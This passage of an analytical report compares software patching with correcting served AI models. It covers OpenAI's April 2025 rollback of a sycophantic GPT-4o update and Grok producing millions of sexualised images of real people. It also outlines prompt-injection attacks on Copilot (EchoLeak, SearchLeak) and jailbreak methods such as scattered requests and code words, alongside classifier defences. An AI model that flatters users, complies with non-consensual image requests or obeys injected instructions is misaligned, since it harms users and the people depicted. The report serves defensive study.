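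CrowdStrike controlled the updates it sent to its customers' machines but could not repair those machines remotely once they had crashed. A provider that runs the software itself does not have this problem. When OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its centrally served model GPT-4o in April 2025, users did not have to repair anything on their own machines.

### Staged rollout and its cost

After the crash, CrowdStrike extended staged rollout to its pattern files. It now sends each new file first to a small test group of machines, a step known as a canary deployment. If nothing goes wrong, it sends the file to successively larger groups, waiting after each step to collect data from the machines. If it detects a problem, it rolls the file back.

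Staging reduces the damage from a bad update but delays a good one. Suppose an update is meant for N machines, and the maker sends it to a share f of them, then waits for a time w before sending it to the rest. If the update is faulty and the maker notices during the wait, fN machines break instead of N. If the update is a sound fix for a flaw that attackers are already using, (1 − f)N machines stay exposed for an extra time w. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to a random 1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines and stopped there, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Staging every update this way would also have delayed each sound one for the other 99 per cent.

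Whether it is worth waiting before sending an update to everyone depends on how often updates are faulty, how much harm the faulty ones do and how quickly attackers move. CrowdStrike had sent its pattern files to everyone at once to counter new attacks quickly. Sending them to a small group first and waiting a few hours would probably have caught this fault, since machines that crash stop reporting to CrowdStrike.

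Waiting is less useful if a fault takes longer to appear. CrowdStrike had released the February version of Falcon in stages, and nothing crashed at any stage despite the mismatch between 20 and 21 values, because no pattern yet used the last field. Waiting longer would have helped only if somebody had also tested that field with a specific value. CrowdStrike has since added such tests for every field and a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list.

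CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they receive pattern files. A hospital, for instance, can wait until other customers have tried a file, but waiting brings back some of the delay that central updating had removed. Google similarly offers a slower Chrome channel to companies that cannot keep up with a release every two weeks, though Mason and Ravichandran call the faster channel the most secure.

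### The attack on SharePoint servers

Organisations can install Microsoft's document-sharing system, SharePoint, on their own servers or use SharePoint Online, which runs on Microsoft's. In July 2025, attackers broke into many of the self-hosted servers, but Microsoft said the flaws they exploited did not affect SharePoint Online. The episode might look like a direct test of central updating.

Krebs on Security (2025) traces the attack to Pwn2Own, a hacking competition where contestants broke into SharePoint in May by combining two flaws. Microsoft issued fixes on 8 July, but at least one was incomplete. On 18 July, the security firm Eye Security first saw large-scale attacks, which used a variant that the fix did not stop. It soon found dozens of compromised servers. Microsoft released an emergency update on 20 July, and one for the 2016 edition on 21 July, according to its *Customer guidance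 for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025). The victims included at least two American federal agencies.

The first break-ins succeeded because the July fix was incomplete. An administrator who installed it on the day it came out was still vulnerable on 18 July. Delays in installation began to matter only when a complete fix existed. By then, attackers had been stealing the keys that a SharePoint server uses to verify data it receives, and they could use a stolen key to return even after the fix was installed. Each owner therefore had to install the update, replace the keys and restart the web server. Many website owners had failed to replace their keys after Heartbleed.

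Microsoft's guidance doesn't explain why SharePoint Online was unaffected. It says that the vulnerabilities apply to "on-premises SharePoint Servers only", which suggests that the hosted version never had them, perhaps because its code or configuration was different. In that case, faster patching wasn't the reason. Alternatively, SharePoint Online may have had related flaws that Microsoft fixed on its own servers before anyone exploited them, as Google did with Heartbleed. That would be a benefit of central updating, but outsiders can't tell which happened.

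If the hosted version did have the same flaws, Microsoft also lacked a complete fix for it until about 20 July. Microsoft advised customers to turn on a Windows feature that scans incoming requests for malicious content, or else consider disconnecting their servers from the internet. On its own servers, it could have turned on the scanning and replaced the keys faster than thousands of separate owners could read the advice and act on it.

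### Insurance claims for hosted and self-hosted email

A better test would compare many organisations that use the same product in hosted and self-hosted form. Insurers have roughly this kind of data for email, because they know which system each customer uses and who makes a claim. In 2023, the American insurer At-Bay reported that organisations with hosted email had significantly fewer security incidents than those that ran their own email servers, such as Microsoft Exchange. According to Dark Reading's *When It Comes to Email Security, the Cloud You Pick Matters*, At-Bay and another insurer, Coalition, advised businesses to use hosted email.

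Later figures make hosting look less important. *Email-driven cyber claims rose nearly 25% in 2023* reports that, in At-Bay's data for 2023, businesses using Exchange made 55 per cent more email claims than average. At-Bay's *2024 InsurSec Rankings Report* (2024) puts claims at 45 per cent above average for Microsoft 365, which includes the hosted version of Exchange, and 54 per cent below average for Google Workspace, Google's hosted service. If all three figures use the same average, Microsoft 365 customers made about 6 per cent fewer claims than businesses that hosted Exchange themselves, while Google Workspace customers made less than a third as many as Microsoft 365 customers.

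None of these comparisons isolates the effect of central updating. At-Bay itself said, in a report covered by Dark Reading, that the gap between Google and Microsoft might have more to do with the organisations using each service than with the services. In addition, three in five email claims in 2023 involved financial fraud, and most of these frauds exploited a relationship with an existing supplier or partner. A criminal who persuades an accountant to pay a false invoice may not need any flaw in the email software, in which case a patch would not stop the crime.

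Insurance claims by customers of hosted email services can also rise quickly, even though these customers don't have to install anything on an email server. At-Bay's *6 key findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* still ranks Google Workspace best among the major email providers, but its customers' rate of claims tripled in a year. The rate for Microsoft 365 customers rose by 65 per cent.

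### The theft of a key to Exchange Online

In May and June 2023, a spy group that investigators link to China read email on Microsoft's hosted service, Exchange Online, including that of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how one stolen key made this possible.

When someone logs in to a service like this, an identity system issues a token, a piece of data signed with a secret key. The email servers accept any token with a valid signature, so whoever has the key can create tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords. The spies had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. It was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but another flaw made the servers accept it for business and government accounts too. Together,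 the key and the flaw gave the spies access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was replacing its consumer keys by hand at the time, but it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It also had no system to warn staff that an old key was still active. Owners of installed software put off patches because they might break something, and Microsoft put off maintenance for much the same reason. Its delay exposed every customer of Exchange Online, whereas a hospital that delays a patch endangers only its own systems and those connected to them.

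A provider can see activity across its whole service, but a customer, the US State Department, noticed this intrusion before Microsoft did. The department had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to detect unusual access to its mailboxes. The rule depended on a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. The rule had raised false alarms before, but when it triggered again in mid-June, the department investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft at first assumed that the spies had stolen passwords or broken into individual devices.

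Once Microsoft understood the attack, it could end the attack for everyone without any customer having to install a fix. According to the board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but according to another part of the review, it discovered the key's role only on 26 June and had cleared the remaining credentials by the 27th. Either way, Microsoft ended the attack less than two weeks after the State Department's report. The spies almost immediately turned to phishing (tricking people into revealing their login details), which suggests that they had lost their access.

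By then, they had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The spies attacked only a tiny fraction of the accounts that the key could open, probably because they were after particular people. Criminals with the same key might have taken far more.

The board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud providers used safeguards that Microsoft lacked, so hosting does not make such a failure inevitable. But the intrusion involved a kind of flaw that fast patching cannot prevent. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how the spies had obtained the key.

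### Hosted software as a reference class

Hosted software is a closer comparison for served models than installed software is, because its provider also controls the running copies. Duebendorfer and Frei called web applications the optimal case for updating, since their users always have the latest version. Central updating does not stop programmers from creating flaws, however. Duebendorfer and Frei also noted that researchers had reported 116 vulnerabilities during 2007 in PHP, a language used to write many web applications.

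Hosted software is also hard to judge from the public record. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers do not always publish a CVE entry for a flaw in their own systems if customers don't need to act. Counts based on the CVE list, including many of those that show how slowly organisations patch, mostly describe software that customers install. These counts probably make hosted services look safer than they are, because they leave out many flaws in those services. The hosted failures that become public are skewed the other way, because providers have more reason to disclose a flaw after attackers have used it against customers, as attackers did with Exchange Online.

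## How OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it served through its chatbot, ChatGPT, and the update made the model flatter its users. The company withdrew the update within days and then published an account of what had gone wrong and when. The account let outsiders follow the flaw from release to repair, which they can seldom do with a hosted service.

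According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was an alignment failure rather than a security flaw. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". "Goals" may be too strong a word for a habit of agreeing with people. The habit reached a very large audience, as about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the withdrawal.

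### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its staff monitored user feedback and internal data for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day.

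The flaw therefore lasted about five days, the time OpenAI took to notice it, decide to roll back the update and complete the rollback.

| Stage | When | Approximate length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Thursday to Sunday | 3 days | 60% |
| Decision | Sunday to Monday | 1 day at most | 20% |
| Distribution | Monday to Tuesday | 1 day | 20% |

OpenAI mostly gave the day of each event but not the hour, so each duration could be off by half a day. The total also depends on which event counts as the end. If that is the system prompt change late on Sunday, the flaw was at full strength for about three and a half days, and detection took up nearly all of that time.

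The rollback reached everyone in about a day, whereas some website owners had still not installed the fix for Heartbleed after two months. But the flawed update had spread just as quickly, reaching every user between Thursday and Friday, because OpenAI controlled the model centrally. Some administrators had avoided Heartbleed because they were still running an older version of OpenSSL, but ChatGPT's users had no older copy to use. Many may not have known that the model had changed, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company later called this a mistake.

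The rollback restored the model's earlier behaviour but could not undo anything people had done on the updated model's advice. The earlier version may also have been somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI described it as "more balanced", and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

### How training came to reward flattery

To update a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

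The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT's users can press. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It has not published how it combines the signals, but a weighted sum of two of them is enough to show how this could happen:

R = (1 − w) · m + w · u

Here m is an answer's score on the main signal, u is its score from user ratings, and w is the weight on user ratings. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 from user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the frank answer has the higher combined score, 0.72 to 0.58. Raising w to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.66 to 0.64, and training begins to favour flattery even though the frank answer still scores higher on the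 main signal.

If two separate changes each raised w by 0.2, a test of either change alone would find nothing wrong. OpenAI describes a similar problem. It tested several changes separately, including ones to user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each looked beneficial, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It was less sure about memory, which worsened sycophancy in some cases but not, as far as OpenAI could tell, in general.

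Training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at the company, as writing that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and that he pointed to differences that could explain the flattery. In its longer account, OpenAI blames training and does not say how much the original prompt contributed. If the prompt was partly responsible, the change on Sunday night removed one of the causes. Otherwise, it only instructed the model to resist a tendency that was still in its weights.

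### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. It also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.

The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the responses of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But such tests partly measure how often people press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the same feedback that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would tend to do well because of that flaw. Releasing an update to a small group first, as CrowdStrike now does, can reveal crashes,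 but it may miss sycophancy because flattered users may report that nothing is wrong.

The best warning came from experienced staff who chatted with the model before release, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI favoured the good test results over these impressions and released the update. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, considered this decision the company's biggest mistake.

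On this view, the decision to release the update matters more than the three days it took to detect the problem, because postponing the update would have prevented the exposure. But the testers' doubts were vague, and a company that stopped every update over such doubts would also hold back good ones. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how strong a warning their doubts were.

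OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only a tester's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It conceded that some problems would escape testing and appear only in real use. Providers still need to notice those problems quickly.

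### Tools for correcting a served model

OpenAI used two tools in April 2025, a new system prompt and a rollback. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes many others that a provider can use when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. It sorts them into limits on who may use the model, how often, with which capabilities and for which purposes, plus complete shutdown. The table below adds system prompts and rollback to the paper's list and orders the tools roughly from fastest to slowest.

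| Tool | What the provider does | How soon it can help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users or features | Bans accounts, caps the number of requests or turns off a feature | Almost at once | Harmless uses may stop too |
| System prompt | Rewrites the model's standing instructions | Within hours | The tendency remains in the weights |
| Input and output filters | Blocks certain requests or answers | At once if the filter exists, later if someone has to build it | A filter stops only what it recognises |
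| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | In about a day for GPT-4o | The earlier version may have the same flaw |
| Retraining | Trains the model further to change its behaviour | After new training and testing | The repair may cause new faults |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model altogether | Quickly once the provider decides, but the decision may be slow | Every user loses the service |

Providers can limit specific features of a model. They can reduce how much text it handles at once, stop customers from training it further, or prevent it from browsing the web and using other programs. They can also keep a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when everyone else loses it.

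A filter is useful when a single answer is clearly dangerous, such as computer code that resembles malware. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic filters for such cases because an answer can't be blocked once the user has it. A filter for flattery would be harder to build, because praise for a business plan is reasonable if the plan is good. The filter would have to assess the plan as well as the answer.

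A rollback helps only if the update introduced the flaw. If a dangerous ability comes from a base model that several versions share, the provider may have to withdraw the older versions too. Retraining can in principle fix the cause, but it may only steer the model away from dangerous answers without removing the ability.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops a problem from spreading, from remediation, which corrects its cause. OpenAI contained the sycophancy within days by changing the prompt and restoring the previous version. To release an improved GPT-4o without the same fault, it still had to revise how it used feedback in training and develop tests for sycophancy.

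### Why providers hesitate

A provider can have all these tools and still be slow to use them. Restricting a model may break products that other companies have built on it. Their customers may blame the provider or move to a competitor, and the provider may have contracts that guarantee a certain level of service. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that a cautious company that withdraws its model could lose customers to a less cautious one that keeps a similar model on sale.

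Shutting down a model is more disruptive when more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it. GPT-4o had hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI could give them the previous version, so the rollback was much less disruptive than a shutdown would have been.

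O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers settle in advance who may restrict a model and what evidence is enough, so that they can make decisions faster. They cite Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop work. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an automatic rule cuts off most users when more than 3 per cent of the model's answers draw complaints. The staff on duty then shut the model down without waking the chief executive. If the threshold for such a rule is too low, staff may start to ignore the frequent false alarms, or the provider may keep withdrawing a model that works properly.

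Automatic rules are most useful when harm builds up faster than people can meet to discuss it. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital 440 million dollars in under an hour. OpenAI's five days would be far too slow for a failure like that. A rule based on complaints would have done little against the April update, since the users who tried it before release had seemed to like it.

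### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In early 2026, users could send a photograph to Grok's public account on X and ask for changes, and the account would post the result publicly. In late December, many users began asking it to undress real women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of himself in a bikini.

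Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, used a broader definition that included men and children. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that Grok had made more than three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The figure for children is the least certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample.

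OpenAI took three days to notice that its model was flattering people, but Grok's images were public from the start. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users, according to Ofcom (2026). X first acted on 8 January, when it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. By then, Grok had been posting an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day for nine days, on the *Times*'s lower estimate. If the rate was steady, restricting image creation on the day Ofcom made contact would have prevented roughly 600,000 of them.

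The first restriction also left several ways to make the images. It stopped free users from making requests in public replies to Grok, but TechSpot reported that they could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by pressing on an image in its app. The separate Grok app did not change. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints that the paid limit was "insulting" and "not effective".

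Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing. According to DW, the new rule also covered paying subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Yet on the afternoon of 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures with an edit button on X, although X had said that only subscribers could edit images with Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia had meanwhile blocked Grok entirely.

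By 22 January, Grok's public account mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis, but it still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Conger and colleagues reported that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where people could make sexual images in private. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) described a think tank's mid-January analysis in which most of the user-generated content from Grok showed nudity or sexual activity.

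Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a more direct test. After X announced its restrictions, nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised images of people, often telling it that the people had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and with 29 of 43 in a second round five days later, according to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes. With so few requests, the fall from 82 to 67 per cent could be due to chance. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, so xAI could probably have made Grok refuse many more of them.

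X and xAI could change Grok for everyone at once, but they acted slowly and one feature at a time. They did not respond to the *Times*'s questions, and it is unclear why they took so long. X may have had a commercial reason to hesitate. On 6 January, its head of product announced that the previous days' traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. Musk himself had also publicised Grok's ability to put people in bikinis. Unlike OpenAI, which regarded flattery as a fault as soon as it noticed it, xAI had to decide how much of a popular feature to give up.

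Regulators could put pressure on X, but their formal powers worked slowly and did not cover everything Grok did. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). In February, *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (Ofcom, 2026) explained that British law did not allow Ofcom to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The law generally covers chatbot images only if users can share them with one another on the service, the chatbot searches the internet to make them, or they are pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages.

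Ofcom's case against X was still open in October, nine months after it began. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had by then narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It had also found a separate fault that let some accounts see pornography without proving their age. X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom raised it.

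## Jailbreaks and prompt injection after the fix has reached everyone

X could change Grok for all its users at once, but its first restrictions left other ways to make the same images. How much a fix helps depends on both how many copies receive it and how many attacks it stops. Suppose a share d of all copies has the fix, and the fix stops a share c of the ways to trigger the flaw. If every copy is open to the same attacks, the fix has closed a share dc of the openings. The Heartbleed fix stopped the leak on any server that had it, so c was about 1, but d took weeks to rise. On a served model, d can go from 0 to nearly 1 in a day, but the remaining share of openings, 1 − c, stays open for every user. Even a small gap can matter a lot, because attackers look for whatever still works.

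### SQL injection and prompt injection

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds each query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, such as one to find the customer with a given name. In an SQL injection, the visitor types text that the database interprets as another command. The flaw in phf similarly made the server run part of a visitor's input as a command.

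Parameterised queries are a complete fix for SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database treats that text as data, even if it looks like a command. A programmer who does this everywhere in a program doesn't have to foresee any particular attack.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a fix. In his example, a recruiter's program uses a language model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. Nothing separates commands from data, because the model receives the program's instructions and the CV as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next.

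Developers can put tags around the CV, or train the model to give the recruiter's instructions priority. Both make an attack less likely to work, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore the hidden line. Willison describes a 2026 study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which found that models cannot reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted text, even with such tags. David C also warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. In the story from *Security Mindset*, the developers who kept extending a filter on their web page had the same trouble, although their flaw had a complete fix.

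He recommends limiting the damage a deceived model can do. For example, when a model reads text from a stranger, the program around it can cut the model's privileges to those the stranger would have. Ordinary code can enforce this limit, so it holds however cleverly the attacker writes. However, it makes an assistant less useful, since the assistant could no longer search the company's files after reading an outsider's email.

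Even a complete fix can take a long time to spread. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and David C puts its peak at around 2010. It became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults. Each program's developers had to change their own code, and no central provider could do it for them.

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, it could put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software would then contact that address automatically, sending the information to the attacker.

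*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past several defences. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a rule restricting which sites the software could contact. Each had a gap, and the Aim Security researchers who found the flaw combined the gaps.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs that spring, deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, so the deployment delay was close to zero. But Microsoft took about four months to produce the fix, while OpenSSL's developers had fixed Heartbleed within a week of hearing from Google. Copilot's users were vulnerable throughout those months, protected only by the flaw's secrecy, though Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had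 exploited it.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft closed this attack route by making Copilot strip certain links and images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly lets customers stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations, which protects against more attacks but makes Copilot less helpful.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He argues that the danger arises whenever a system has access to private data, reads text an attacker may have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of the three would prevent this kind of theft. An email assistant can hardly work without the first two, so its developers mostly have to restrict how it sends information out, and they may overlook a route by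 which data can leave.

In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, the security firm Varonis disclosed another way to steal data through Copilot. The Next Web reported that the attack, SearchLeak, combined three bugs and needed the victim to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link carried instructions for Copilot inside a search request, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*. A filter on incoming emails would not have stopped the attack. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

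### CSET's predictions

In *Securing AI*, a CSET report published eight months before ChatGPT's release, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued that patches for AI systems are partial and costly, and that attacks are brittle. They also predicted that many systems would stay vulnerable because their makers could not or would not fix them, and that flaws would often be specific to one user's model.

The prediction about user-specific flaws fits served language models poorly. Lohn and Hoffman had in mind systems such as a phone's face recognition, which adapts to its owner. Most users of a chatbot share the same weights, so an attack or a fix that works for one will usually work for others. Some businesses are exceptions because they train a model further on their own data, and the damage from an attack like EchoLeak depends on which files the victim's assistant can open. The vendor alone repaired both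 Copilot flaws, although Lohn and Hoffman expected responsibility for repairs to shift from vendors to users.

Their doubts about practical attacks were reasonable in 2022, when a pattern painted on a missile launcher might fool a classifier from one angle but not from another. EchoLeak has since worked against a commercial product, although it had no known victims. Jailbreaks now work reliably too, but some make the model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two that break up a request and disguise the answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 normally got 74 per cent of a set of hard science questions right, but it got 32 and 49 per cent under the two attacks. Someone who uses such a jailbreak to get dangerous instructions may therefore get wrong ones. The difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find other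 jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

Lohn and Hoffman argued that patches are only partly effective and have drawbacks. They cited a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle changes to a picture. The winning entry's accuracy on normal images fell from 79 to 62 per cent, and attacks still fooled it more than half the time. They also noted that OpenAI had left a bug in GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated 4.6 million dollars.

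### Why retraining reaches some cases and disturbs others

A developer who wants a model to stop answering a dangerous request can train it on examples of that request followed by a refusal. Each step lowers the loss on those examples, L_fix, but it also changes the loss on any other case, L_other, because all cases share the weights θ. For a small step of size η, the change is approximately

ΔL_other ≈ −η (∇θ L_fix · ∇θ L_other)

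The product in brackets measures how far the two cases need the same change in the weights. If someone rewords the dangerous request slightly, the product is probably positive, and the model learns to refuse that version too. If someone disguises the request in a code or an unusual format, the product may be close to zero, in which case the model still answers even though it passes every test on plainly worded requests. For a student's harmless chemistry question, which the model should answer, the product may be negative, in which case the training makes the model more likely to refuse.

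Developers add examples of harmless questions and disguised requests to the training data to reduce these problems. But they can test only a sample of the possible inputs, and an attacker can search the rest.

A model update can improve protection against some kinds of misuse but not others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the same collection of jailbreaks on two versions of xAI's model Grok. It counted universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, if they succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse. When experts chose the combinations of tricks, ten such jailbreaks worked for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, which included chemical weapons and hacking, the number stayed about the same or rose. The test could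 not show whether xAI had retrained the model or added a filter for biology.

Timm and colleagues adapted most of their tricks from public sources instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have blocked the exact prompts already in circulation. A new prompt built on the same idea often still worked. When fix coverage is low on a served model, the fix blocks the published attack for every user but leaves them all exposed to a close variant.

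### Filters around the model

A provider can also leave the main model's weights unchanged and add a classifier, a second model that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Since the classifier runs on the provider's machines, the provider can retrain it whenever a new attack appears, without changing how the main model responds to requests the classifier lets through.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that starts from one example of each type of jailbreak. A language model wrote many similar jailbreaks, and the researchers trained a classifier on them. This cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks like the examples, and by about 15 for attacks that differed more. The approach is meant to block later attacks after a first one succeeds, so it depends on the provider noticing the first.

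Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are designed to block attacks that nobody has seen yet. The company writes a constitution, a set of rules about what is allowed, such as help with college chemistry, and what is not, such as help with making certain chemical weapons. It uses a language model to generate many examples of both and trains the classifiers on them. According to Anthropic, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

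That version checked requests and answers separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across a long piece of text, or by having the model answer in innocent-sounding code words. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request, making code words easier to recognise. This took 50 per cent more computing than the old filters. To reduce the computing needed, they had a small classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computing and passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the larger classifier.

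Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack each design with eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted an attack as a serious success if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Serious successes | Attempts | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
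| Separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in computing power needed. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1 per cent as much as the model itself, so Lohn and Hoffman's expectation that security fixes would be expensive no longer holds for this kind of filter. The new design accounts for only part of the improvement in false refusals, because the old design's rate had already fallen from 0.38 per cent in the first published version to 0.073 per cent in this comparison.

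The evidence on security is weaker because there were so few successes. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious successes on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time if attempts were independent. The designs also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Nobody in the reward programme got all eight answers out of either of the last two designs, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

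### How much effort an attack takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the safeguards of leading models for several years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they examined. This supports Lohn and Hoffman's prediction that many systems would stay vulnerable.

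However, the time needed had increased a great deal. The report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known trick to get the earlier model to answer requests about biological weapons in 10 minutes. On the later model, an expert spent more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. The testers expected a novice to take far longer.

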